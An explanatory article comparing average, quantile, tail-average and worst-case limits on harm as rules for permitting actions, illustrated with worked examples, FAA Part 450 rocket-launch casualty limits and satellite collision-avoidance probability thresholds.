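# Average, quantile and worst-case limits on harm as rules for permitting an action

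## How a permission rule turns uncertain harm into yes or no

A permission rule allows an action when a number summarising its possible harm is at or below a fixed limit, and refuses it otherwise. Regulators apply such rules to rocket launches, banks to trading positions, and engineers to satellites, cars and, more recently, AI agents. Before the action, its harm is uncertain and could take a range of values, each with some probability. Someone therefore has to choose how to reduce that range to one number, and the choice affects which actions the rule allows.

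An action is anything the rule can allow or refuse, such as one launch, one trade, or a policy, which is a procedure that picks a step in every situation that may come up. Harm is a number, zero or greater, that measures how bad the outcome is, whether in deaths, dollars or broken parts. A risk measure is a function that turns the whole distribution of harm into one number. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022), a survey of the mathematics, initially requires only that the measure equal the harm when the harm is certain. The limit is the number the risk measure may not exceed, and the admissible set is the set of actions that pass. A rule is more conservative the more actions it refuses, including some that would have turned out safe.

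Limiting harm is different from trading it against benefit. A trade-off subtracts a penalty for each unit of expected harm from an action's benefit, and the best action is the one with the highest result. If the penalty is one point per unit, an action with benefit 50 and expected harm 30 scores 20 and beats a harmless action with benefit 15. A limit of 10 on expected harm would forbid the first action even if its benefit were 5,000. Under a limit, benefit matters only for choosing among the actions that pass.

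*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes both approaches for reinforcement learning, the training of a program by trial, error and reward. It gives the usual reason for preferring a limit: someone has to tune the weights in a weighted sum, and the sum does not guarantee that harm stays below any particular level. But the two approaches are similar, because a standard method for finding the best policy under a limit also gives harm a weight. The method raises the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit. The approaches differ mainly in whether people fix the weight or the limit in advance.

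### Four ways to summarise harm

In this section, X is the harm of an action, P is probability and E is the average. Levels are confidence levels, so 95% always refers to the worst 5% of outcomes by probability. Papers differ on this convention. Royset writes α = 0.95 for that level, as do Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) write α = 0.05 for the same level in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*. Copying a formula from one paper into another without checking the convention can turn the average of the worst 5% into the average of the worst 95%.

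Expected harm, or simply the average, weights each possible harm x by its probability p:

E[X] = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Royset finds the average meaningful when people make the same decision repeatedly, care about overall performance and are fairly sure of their probabilities. It is less useful for an earthquake or a Mars landing, because a good average over many imagined landings gives little reassurance about the one that takes place. Majumdar and Pavone similarly argue that a passenger would not be reassured to learn that a self-driving car does not crash on average.

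The quantile at the 95% level, which banks know as value at risk or VaR, is the smallest amount that harm exceeds with probability at most 5%:

Q(X) = the smallest z for which P(X > z) ≤ 0.05

A limit on the quantile is equivalent to a limit on a probability, because the quantile is at most L exactly when the probability of harm above L is at most 5%. If P(X > L) ≤ 0.05, then L is one of the candidates z in the definition, so Q(X), the smallest candidate, cannot be larger than L. Conversely, if Q(X) ≤ L, harm exceeds L no more often than it exceeds Q(X), which is at most 5% of the time. Engineers usually write the probability version and call it a chance constraint. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead convert a limit on the probability of an unsafe event into a limit on a quantile, because they found the probability too hard to train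 against directly.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, also proves that the 95% quantile of harm equals the worst harm left after removing outcomes with a total probability of up to 5%, chosen to make that worst harm as small as possible. A quantile limit is therefore a worst-case limit on the outcomes that remain.

The tail average at the 95% level is the average harm over the worst 5% of the probability. It goes by conditional value at risk (CVaR), expected shortfall and, in Royset's survey, superquantile:

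T(X) = Q(X) + E[max(0, X − Q(X))] / 0.05

The tail average covers the worst 5% of the probability, which may include only part of an outcome's probability. Suppose an action causes harm of 200 with probability 3% and otherwise none. Its 95% quantile is 0. The worst 5% consists of the whole 3% with harm 200 plus 2% from the harmless case, so the tail average is (0.03 × 200 + 0.02 × 0) / 0.05 = 120. Averaging only the outcomes above the quantile would give 200, and averaging those at or above it would give 6. Sarykalin and colleagues emphasize this splitting because it keeps the tail average from jumping when the level changes slightly, as the other two averages can.

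The worst case is the largest harm among the outcomes, or among the models of the world, that the rule's author takes to be possible:

W(X) = the largest value X can take

A worst-case limit doesn't use probabilities, which suits situations where there is little information to estimate them. But it can be too strict. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". If harm follows a normal or exponential distribution, its largest possible value is infinite, as Royset notes, so no finite limit permits the action.

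### Five actions under one limit

The table compares five actions, with the limit set at 10 and the level at 95%. The last column lists the measures under which each action passes.

| Action | Possible harm | Average | Quantile | Tail average | Worst case | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 for certain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | all four |
| B | 200 with probability 0.03, else 0 | 6 | 0 | 120 | 200 | average, quantile |
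| C | 1,000 with probability 0.03, else 0 | 30 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 | quantile |
| D | 20 with probability 0.10, else 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 | average |
| E | 400 with probability 0.001, else 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 8 | 400 | average, quantile, tail average |

Each average is the probability of harm times its size. The quantile is 0 in B, C and E, however large the harm, because harm occurs no more than 5% of the time. In D, harm occurs 10% of the time, so the quantile is 20. The tail average of D is also 20, because the worst 5% of the probability lies entirely inside that 10%. The worst 5% of E is almost all harmless, so its tail average is 0.001 × 400 / 0.05 = 8.

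A limit on the average therefore permits A, B, D and E. A limit on the quantile permits A, B, C and E. A limit on the tail average permits A and E, and a limit on the worst case permits only A.

Action C shows a problem with the quantile, which would still be 0 if the possible harm were ten million instead of 1,000. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At the 70% level the quantiles are 2 and 1.99, so anyone choosing by the quantile would pick the second controller, even though the first has the lower tail average.

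The quantile ignores how large the harms beyond it are, which is useful when nobody knows the tail well. If the harm in B were really 2,000 and someone had estimated it at 200, the quantile would still be right, but the tail average would be off by a factor of ten. Sarykalin and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the tail average without a good model of the tail. Their advice is not much help when extreme outcomes are the reason for having a rule.

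Oddly, the strictest rule, the worst-case limit, permits only A, which does harm every time and has the second-highest expected harm of the five actions. Taking A a thousand times would cause 8,000 units of harm, compared with an average of 400 for E, usually with at most one bad event. A worst-case limit rules out actions that could cause a large harm at once, but it can permit actions whose moderate harms add up.

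### Which sets lie inside which

Part of this pattern holds for every list of actions. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes cannot exceed the worst outcome, so T(X) ≤ W(X). The tail average equals the quantile plus a nonnegative amount, so Q(X) ≤ T(X). The average of the worst 5% cannot be lower than the average of all outcomes, so E[X] ≤ T(X).

If all the rules use the same limit and level, any action that passes on the worst case also passes on the tail average, and any action that passes on the tail average also passes on both the quantile and the average. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which introduced that term, states that portfolios with a low tail average necessarily have a low value at risk, the quantile measure used in finance. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call one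 limit a conservative approximation of another when its admissible set lies inside the other's, so that meeting the first guarantees meeting the second.

The average and the quantile have no such relation. C passes on the quantile but fails on the average, and D does the reverse. Smooth distributions behave the same way, so the lumpy numbers in the example are not the cause. Jung and colleagues describe a car with two routes to its goal. The first route has the lower average cost but the longer tail, and is more likely to cost more than 10. If 10 marks a catastrophe, a limit on the average favours the route more likely to end in one. Royset compares two smooth distributions of loss with identical averages and standard deviations. Losses reach 1 under the first and only 1/3 under the second, but at the 80% level the first has the lower quantile, 0.106 against 0.122. Its tail average is higher,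 0.404 against 0.230.

A tail-average rule is stricter than a quantile rule with the same limit and level, but not necessarily stricter than one with a different limit or level. If the level of the quantile rule rises from 95% to 98%, B and C fail because their 3% chance of harm exceeds the 2% that the rule now ignores. The quantile rule then permits only A and E, the same actions that the tail-average rule permits at 95%. Sarykalin and colleagues report a credit portfolio in which the 95% tail average equals the 99% quantile, and they object to comparing the two measures at equal levels because the measures then describe different parts of the distribution.

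### When harm either happens or does not

Many rules concern an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a collision between two satellites. If harm is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average is p and the tail average is min(1, p/0.05). The quantile is 0 if p is at most 0.05 and 1 if p is larger. The worst case is 1 whenever p is above 0.

| Probability of harm | Average | Quantile | Tail average | Worst case |
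|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any limit L from 0 up to but not including 1, each of these rules caps p. The average caps it at L, the tail average at 0.05 × L, the quantile at 0.05 whatever L is, and the worst case at zero. Choosing a measure therefore means choosing how small p has to be. Kushwaha and colleagues fit failure probabilities into the standard framework for average costs by assigning a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else. The expected cost is then the probability of failure, apart from any discounting of later steps.

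For collisions and similar events, disagreements over measures are mostly about a single number. Majumdar and Pavone accept probability limits for such events but reject them where harms vary in size, because a probability limit treats a harm just over the threshold the same as one a thousand times larger.

### Converting one limit into another

Sometimes people want to guarantee one thing and can only compute another. Two inequalities help, and both depend on harm never being negative.

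Markov's inequality turns an average into a probability. For any positive amount t,

P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X] / t

Outcomes with harm of at least t contribute at least t × P(X ≥ t) to the average, and the remaining outcomes cannot lower it. A limit of 10 on the average therefore guarantees that harm of 200 or more has a probability of at most 5%, and harm of 1,000 or more a probability of at most 1%. For B, the inequality gives a bound of 6/200 = 3%, which is exactly the true probability, so no one can tighten the inequality without further information about the distribution.

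Wachi and colleagues use a similar bound for sequences of steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step is no higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. With ten steps, each unsafe with probability 1%, the expected number is 0.1, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most 10%. If the steps are independent, the true probability is 9.6%, close to the bound. If either all ten steps are unsafe or none are, the true probability is 1%, and a rule that limits the expected number is ten times stricter than necessary.

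The other inequality bounds the tail average. At the 95% level,

T(X) ≤ E[X] / 0.05 = 20 × E[X]

The average harm over the worst 5% of the probability is at most 20 times the overall average, because that 5% can contribute at most the whole of the overall average, and the contribution is divided by 0.05. The bound also follows from a formula in Royset's survey, which gives the tail average as the minimum over all numbers c of c + E[max(0, X − c)] / 0.05. Setting c = 0 gives the bound. The tail average equals the bound for B, C and E, whose harm fits entirely inside the worst 5%. For A, the tail average is 8 and the bound is 160. At the 99% level, the factor is 100 instead of 20.

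Someone who can estimate only averages could therefore limit the average to 0.5, which guarantees that the tail average and the quantile both stay within 10. Of the five actions, that rule permits only E. It rejects A, even though A can never do more than 8 units of harm and passes all the original tests.

As C shows, a limit on the quantile does not limit the average unless harm has a known ceiling. If that ceiling is M, a quantile of at most 10 guarantees an average of at most 10 + 0.05 × M. This guarantee is weak for a ceiling of 1,000, where it only limits the average to 60.

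### What the measure leaves open

Whoever writes a permission rule must choose a measure of harm and also decide what the probabilities range over, where to set the limit, and what happens when the rule doesn't permit an action.

An average can be taken over the steps of a task, over whole runs, over users, or over rival models of the world. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference between a limit on the average over runs and a limit on each run. In its toy problem, every move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the game. With a cap of 5 on the damage in every run, the best policy moves left five times and stops. With a cap of 5 on average damage, a policy that moves left with probability 5/6 at each turn is also optimal. It earns the same average reward, but about a third of its runs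 do more than 5 units of damage, and about one in twenty do more than 16. The policy that always stops after five moves also meets the average limit, but that limit gives no reason to prefer it.

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot and a small drone under limits on a whole policy, including limits on the probability of leaving a safe region at any point during a run. They contrast this with filters that check each control action separately, which can keep the robot safe but do not find the best policy that satisfies the limit. They also stress that a limit on the probability of a collision during a run is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. Wachi and colleagues observe that safety is usually higher and reward usually lower when the limit must hold with certainty instead of on average.

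Simeone also distinguishes a guarantee that holds for each observation from one that holds only on average over observations. Suppose 90% of the cases a system meets are easy and it never fails on them, but it fails on half of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, even though a person with a hard case faces a 50% chance of failure.

Theory offers little help in setting the limit. Sarykalin and colleagues concede that there is little guidance on what probability to demand. They add that when there are several requirements, one must also decide whether to limit each separately or all of them jointly. If the probabilities of failing two requirements are limited separately to 1% and 5%, the probability of failing at least one can be up to 6%. Moving a limit can also have a large effect. If the limit in the five-action example rises from 10 to 20, D passes under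 all four measures. If it falls to 5, only D and E pass under the average, and no action passes under the worst case.

Kushwaha and colleagues avoid that difficulty by assuming that the admissible set is non-empty, but a working rule must specify what to do when no action is permitted. Simeone lists some options: the system can abstain, hand the decision to a human or a larger model, or take a safe default action whose result is predictable even if it is never the best one. To score an abstention, one can assign a fixed penalty or count the result of whatever decision the human or larger model makes. The second method is more work, but it shows that refusing is also an action with consequences. Suppose the default does 12 units of harm for certain, as leaving a patient untreated might. An average limit of 5 refuses A, which does 8 units of harm for certain, and the system then falls back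 on a default that does more harm in every possible outcome.

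## Rocket launch licences: a limit on expected casualties

A rocket that fails in flight can drop debris on people who have nothing to do with the launch. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. The FAA (2026) announced in March that all licences now fall under Part 450, a set of regulations that replaced four older rules. Under Section 450.101, an operator may begin a flight only if the risk to the public stays within several numerical limits.

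The table gives the limits for one launch from eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online text of the section as of August 2026.

| Who or what is at risk | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public as a whole | Expected casualties | 0.0001 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations, as a whole | Expected casualties | 0.0002 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
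| Any one member of neighbouring staff | Probability of becoming a casualty | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by debris that could cause a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Critical assets | Probability of loss of function | 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

A launch must meet every limit. At the first limit, which is on collective risk, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. That limit excludes staff of neighbouring operations and people in aircraft, who have separate limits. The individual limit is needed because the collective limit alone would let an operator put the whole 1-in-10,000 risk on a single person living near the launch site.

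In November 2026 the FAA corrected six errors and inconsistencies in its space regulations. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the agency says the corrections change no obligations. The FAA has also proposed larger changes but has not yet adopted them.

### Computing expected casualties

The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), a guidance document for operators, describes one accepted way to do the calculation. Analysts first list the ways the vehicle can fail, called failure modes, such as an engine losing thrust, a tank bursting or the guidance computer steering the wrong way. They estimate the probability of each mode and simulate many such failures at different moments in the flight. Each simulation ends where the vehicle breaks up or hits the ground intact.

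From that point the analysts work out where the fragments could land, which gives a spread of probabilities over the ground, the debris footprint. They lay the footprint over a map of where people are and how well buildings shelter them. A casualty is anyone who dies or suffers an injury serious enough to need hospital treatment. In simplified form, each group of fragments adds the following amount for each town it could reach:

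number of fragments × probability that a given fragment lands in the town × people in the town × probability that a landing fragment injures a given resident

The sum over all groups and towns is the expected number of casualties if the failure happens. The formula leaves out some complications, such as two fragments hitting the same person.

Suppose a failure produces 50 similar fragments and two towns lie within reach. Each town covers 10 square kilometres, and each fragment endangers anyone within an area of 5 square metres. A fragment that lands in a town therefore has a 5 in 10 million chance of injuring any given resident.

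| Town | People | Chance that a given fragment lands there | Expected fragments | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Second | 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Both | 60,000 | 0.024 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

Finally, the analysts multiply the expected casualties if the failure happens by the probability of that failure. If that probability is 0.01 and a normal flight hurts nobody, the launch has 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 expected casualties. This equals the collective limit, so the launch passes. With several failure modes, the analysts do this for each mode and add the results.

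### Why the rule also limits casualties after a failure

The collective limit treats two launches alike if both average 0.0001 casualties, even though their risks can be very different. One might have a 1% chance of a failure that causes 0.01 casualties on average, and the other a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that kills or injures a hundred people.

Part 450 therefore also requires protection against "high consequence events", a term that covers accidents with multiple casualties, massive toxic releases and extensive damage to property or the environment. The FAA's standard measure for them is conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties given that a particular failure happens:

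E[casualties | failure] = (expected casualties from that failure) / (probability of that failure)

The limit is 0.001, and it applies to "any reasonably foreseeable failure mode, in any significant period of flight". It counts only people in uncontrolled areas, where neither the operator nor anyone under agreement with it controls access. If both towns in the example are uncontrolled, the launch has 0.01 conditional expected casualties, ten times the limit, even though it meets the limit on the overall average.

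The FAA says it chose a conditional measure so that the result would not depend on the vehicle's probability of failure. This matters most for new rockets, which have flown too few times for anyone to know that probability well. If an operator revises its estimate of that probability from 1% to 0.1%, the overall average falls by 90%, while the conditional measure stays at 0.01.

The rule averages casualties within each failure mode and then takes the highest of those averages. A second launch has three failure modes, at most one of which can happen.

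| Failure mode | Probability | Expected casualties if it happens | Contribution to overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank bursts | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000004 |
| Engine loses thrust | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.000015 |
| Guidance steers the rocket inland | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |
| Any of the three | 0.0501 | 0.00078 | 0.000039 |

The overall average is 0.000039, well within the limit of 0.0001. The average over all failures, 0.00078, is also within its limit of 0.001, because the two mild failures are much more common than the guidance failure. But the guidance failure alone has a conditional number of 0.2, 200 times the limit. Like the tail average, the conditional number focuses on bad outcomes, but it groups them by cause instead of selecting them by their share of the probability.

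The FAA counts every reasonably foreseeable failure mode, with no minimum probability. A mode is foreseeable if a methodical assessment of the whole system would identify it, and the FAA says brainstorming is not methodical enough. Much therefore depends on which modes are listed, just as worst-case rules for automated driving depend on which behaviour of other road users counts as reasonable.

The result also depends on the length of the period over which casualties are averaged. Suppose a failure would cause 0.05 casualties on average during the one second in which a rocket passes a town, and none during the other 99 seconds of a phase. If a failure is equally likely at every moment, the average over the phase is 0.0005, and the launch meets the limit. If each second is assessed separately, the highest average is 0.05, and the launch exceeds the limit. The FAA wants intervals of one second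 or less, unless the operator can show that a longer one captures the risk, because long periods can hide the potential for accidents with multiple casualties.

### What the conditional number still averages away

The measure is still an average within one failure mode and one second of flight. A limit of 0.001 allows a failure that injures one person in one case out of 1,000, or one that injures a hundred people in one case out of 100,000. The FAA mentions a risk profile, which would distinguish the two by plotting the probability of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on. Operators may propose it as an alternative, though the agency warns that it can take much more work.

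The agency also uses a risk profile to compare rockets with small aircraft. Between 1982 and 2019, 117 of 12,644 fatal small-aircraft accidents killed someone on the ground, and the average was close to 0.01 ground deaths per accident. An operator that proposes a risk profile should show that it is at least ten times lower than the profile for small aircraft. This test compares rocket casualties with aircraft deaths, and the FAA estimates that ground casualties are about three times as likely as ground deaths. If casualties were counted for both, the required margin would be closer to thirty times.

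A shortcut in the guidance weakens the calculation. The operator simulates at least 300 failures per mode and interval, and computes expected casualties for each. If fewer than 0.3% of the results exceed one hundredth of the limit, the FAA considers the requirement met and requires no further calculation. This is a limit on a quantile, so, as in the previous section, it ignores how large the remaining results are. With 1,000 simulations, two could show one expected casualty each and the rest none. The average would be 0.002, twice the limit, and the launch would still pass. Where the shortcut does not apply, the method adds a margin for sampling error, because a few large results sometimes account for most of the average.

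### What an operator can do above the limit

An operator whose conditional number is too high can still comply by using flight abort or by showing that the vehicle is reliable enough. Flight abort means ending the flight, for instance by destroying the vehicle, when the vehicle strays past preset limits.

The standard a flight abort system must meet depends on the conditional expected casualties, calculated as if the system did not exist. One standard applies between 0.001 and 0.01, and a stricter one above 0.01. The first example, at exactly 0.01, needs only the lower standard. The operator must also set its abort limits so that failures that take the rocket off course cause no more than 0.01 conditional expected casualties, whether the flight is aborted or continues outside the limits of a useful mission. This is ten times the limit for a launch without flight abort. An operator whose system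 meets the stricter standard can skip this calculation if its abort limits keep all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas.

Aborting a flight can also cause harm, because the destroyed rocket still falls. The eCFR text requires abort limits that avoid ending a flight when that would create more collective risk than letting it continue.

Demonstrated reliability is much harder to establish. The FAA bases its standard on aircraft that are allowed to fly over cities. Small aircraft have a fatal accident in about 8 of every million flights. To show a failure rate that low with only 50% confidence, an operator would need about 87,000 flights without a failure. The agency expects that at first only the phases of flight in which an aircraft carries the rocket could qualify.

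For vehicles that could do more damage, the FAA draws a line between two points, one for small aircraft and one for airliners. Airliners have about 0.8 fatal accidents per million flights, with about one ground death per fatal accident. From the first point to the second, the tolerated probability of failure falls by a factor of 10 and the harm per failure rises by a factor of 100, so expected harm per flight rises tenfold. This option is therefore more lenient towards large accidents than a fixed limit on average harm would be. The line reflects what aviation regulators already accept for aircraft, and the FAA describes the relationship between the two points as an assumption.

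### Objections and proposed changes

Operators complain about both the method's cost and its wording. One proposal of November 2026 deals with vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled, through natural drag. Abort does not apply to these vehicles and none comes close to the required reliability, which leaves only the casualty calculation, and the FAA concedes that this can be labour-intensive. According to Jspace News, the proposal would let operators show instead that the vehicle breaks up enough to rule out a single event expected to cause multiple casualties. The estimated saving per applicant is about 60 hours of engineering work, or $5,777.

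The FAA argues that safety would be equivalent, because the fragments spread over very large and mostly empty areas and the collective limit still applies. This argument is most convincing when the vehicle is certain to return uncontrolled. The overall and conditional averages for the whole reentry are then the same, so any vehicle that meets the collective limit of 0.0001 also meets the conditional limit of 0.001. If an uncontrolled return would follow only from an unlikely failure, a low overall average is weaker evidence of equivalent safety.

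A second proposal would let operators stop using abort in one phase of flight and resume using it in a later one. At present, they may stop using abort to protect against high consequence events only if the conditions for stopping hold for the rest of the flight.

The third change addresses a dispute over what to average. Some applicants computed one conditional number for flights that end in abort and another for flights that stray, while others counted only one of the two outcomes. The new wording would require a single average over both for each failure mode and period. If abort works in 90% of cases and leaves 0.002 expected casualties, and the other 10% of cases leave 0.05, the average is 0.0068. This meets the limit of 0.01, although the second outcome would exceed it if computed separately. The FAA presents the change as a clarification, but it could allow more launches by operators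 who had computed two numbers.

In December 2026 the Transportation Department, which oversees the FAA, announced a proposal to leave launch company personnel out of a required assessment of harm from debris. Leaving them out can lower the computed harm without making the launch any safer for them. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised faster progress "without compromising on safety" (Novelly, 2026, *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*). Jan Hasselman, an attorney at the environmental group Earthjustice, sees a broader pattern of deregulation at a time when space activity needs more oversight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*, expects a broader overhaul of licensing in 2027.

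The aviation magazine Flying reports that companies and lawmakers have criticised slow reviews and licensing delays under Part 450, while others worry that the FAA is too permissive. These complaints concern the whole licensing process and do not identify launches that the casualty limits stopped. Refusals would be a poor measure of the limits' effect, because an operator that calculates too high a risk can change the design or route long before applying for a licence. The FAA advises operators to compute conditional expected casualties while they are still designing the vehicle, since adding an abort system during preparations for a particular launch is generally not feasible.

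The casualty limits apply to each launch separately, so they do not cap the total. Novelly reports 217 commercial launches from the United States in 2025 and a government target of 10,000 licensed launches a year by 2035. If every launch were exactly at the collective limit, the expected number of public casualties would rise from about 0.02 a year at the 2025 launch rate to one a year at the target rate. The FAA had a rolling limit for aircraft, but eliminated it in October 2026 under a policy that accepts more risk from debris, according to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*.

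## Satellite collision avoidance: a limit on probability

A launch licence limits the average number of casualties. When a satellite is about to pass close to another object, operators instead limit the probability of a single event, a collision. The satellite stays on course if the computed probability is below a threshold and manoeuvres otherwise. The rule permits or forbids staying on course, so a more conservative rule means more manoeuvres. Banks' quantile limits are also probability limits, but on losses that vary in size.

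Tracking networks typically discover a close approach about seven days ahead, and new data arrive several times a day. NASA operators usually have to decide about two days before the encounter whether to move the satellite, and the typical threshold is a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*). Before the 1990s, operators had only the predicted miss distance. Without knowing how accurate it was, they needed wide margins and had many false alarms.

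Needless manoeuvres use up fuel and disrupt planned operations, while wrongly deciding not to manoeuvre could lose the satellite, according to *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). A threshold implies a judgement about this trade-off. If each manoeuvre removes a collision risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, an operator makes an average of 10,000 manoeuvres for each collision it avoids. Few operators seem to have chosen their threshold by weighing these harms. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, observe that the thresholds evolved with little formal consideration of how to set them.

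### Starlink's stricter threshold

SpaceX, which runs the Starlink internet satellites, uses a threshold of 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the common one. In a July filing with the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 manoeuvres in six months. That is 36 a year per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation satellite. The table also includes earlier counts from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* and Altagrove's *SpaceX*, an article on SpaceX's previous filing.

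| Six months to the end of | Manoeuvres | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 | |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 2.85 times as many |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 3% more |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 39% more |

The threshold did not change between the last two periods, so it cannot explain the 39% rise. The fleet grew only from just over 9,000 to about 10,000 satellites. Traffic from other operators may account for some of the rest. One Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, caused 1,143 Starlink manoeuvres in the first of these periods and 1,740 in the second. SpaceX also planned to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during 2026, which changes the objects they pass near.

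Fleet growth does not seem to fully explain the near-tripling in early 2025. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) puts the fleet at about 6,000 satellites in 2024, so it could have grown by only about half by the following May. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international space safety association, points out that doubling the satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet. At that rate, growth by half would multiply the number of manoeuvres by 2.25 at most. A stricter threshold probably explains part of the remainder. SpaceX once used 1 in 100,000, and Space Intel Report counted 2,219 manoeuvres in six months under that rule.

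Data on a fixed set of encounters separate the two effects better. Elkantassi and colleagues computed collision probabilities for 76,225 close encounters in NASA's records. When they used the actual size of each mission's satellite, 318 encounters exceeded 1 in 10,000 and 7,045 exceeded 1 in 10 million. Five per cent, or about 3,800, exceeded 1.6 in a million. A threshold of 3 in 10 million lies between the last two levels, so it would flag between 12 and 22 times as many encounters as the common threshold of 1 in 10,000. If Starlink's encounters were similar, the common threshold would have required roughly 9,000 to 17,000 manoeuvres instead of 207,152. This is a rough estimate, partly because SpaceX also manoeuvres under additional criteria based on miss distance.

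Even the stricter rule leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics, told Pultarova that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, and that these risks add up over a million manoeuvres. SpaceX also lists 22 encounters in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were late, inconsistent or inaccurate.

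### How worse tracking lowers the probability

Poor predictions also distort the collision probability. In the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion at closest approach, let d be the predicted miss distance and s the standard deviation of the position error, assumed equal in both directions. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects. A collision happens if the true miss distance is less than R.

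If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability per unit of area at distance d from its centre is exp(−d²/2s²) / (2πs²). The positions that mean a collision form a disc of area πR². For a disc small enough that the density hardly varies across it, multiplying the two gives

P ≈ (R²/2s²) × exp(−d²/2s²)

A larger error s makes a large mistake in the predicted distance more likely, which raises the second factor, but it also spreads the probability over a wider area, which lowers the first. As s grows, P therefore rises and then falls. Engineers call this fall "probability dilution". The table shows it for R = 20 metres and d = 1,000 metres.

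| Position error s | Collision probability | Threshold 1 in 10,000 | Threshold 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2 in 100 million | stay | stay |
| 707 m | 1.5 in 10,000 | manoeuvre | manoeuvre |
| 2 km | 4.4 in 100,000 | stay | manoeuvre |
| 10 km | 2 in a million | stay | manoeuvre |

At 200 metres, the probability is low because the data show that the objects will almost certainly miss. At 10 kilometres, it is low because the objects could be almost anywhere. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident that they are not side by side. If we know only that both are in the car park, they are still unlikely to be side by side, but better information might show that they are.

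An operator with an error of 707 metres could therefore turn a refusal into permission by throwing away tracking data. Understating the error can do the same. If the true error is 707 metres and the operator reports 200, the calculated probability falls from 1.5 in 10,000 to 2 in 100 million. SpaceX complains that some other operators publish "overly optimistic covariances", meaning error estimates that are too small.

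A stricter threshold is still subject to dilution, but only at larger errors. In this example, the common threshold permits staying on course again once the error exceeds about 1.2 kilometres, while Starlink's does so only above about 26 kilometres.

### How many real collisions the rule would catch

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that dilution is a symptom of a deeper problem. Suppose the data predict a direct hit (d = 0). The computed probability of collision is then at its highest for a given error s, but it is still only about R²/2s². If the error is ten times the combined radius, that is 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of a miss whatever the tracking data show. If the error is more than 71 times the radius, the probability is below 1 in 10,000 even for a predicted direct hit.

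They also calculated how often a threshold would catch a collision that really was coming. Tracking errors make the predicted miss distance vary even when the true distance is zero. For a head-on collision, the quantity exp(−d²/2s²) is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator manoeuvres when P exceeds the threshold T, which happens when this quantity exceeds 2Ts²/R². The share of head-on collisions caught is therefore

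1 − 2Ts²/R², or zero if this is negative

The first threshold in the table is one that NASA's collision-avoidance team used for high-risk encounters at the time.

| Error s as a multiple of R | 4.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 65% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

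Balch and colleagues conclude that lowering the threshold is unproductive, because every encounter would need a different threshold to keep the detection rate consistent. That seems too harsh. Starlink's low threshold would catch most head-on collisions across a wide range of errors, provided the stated errors are right. Its detection rate still depends on tracking quality.

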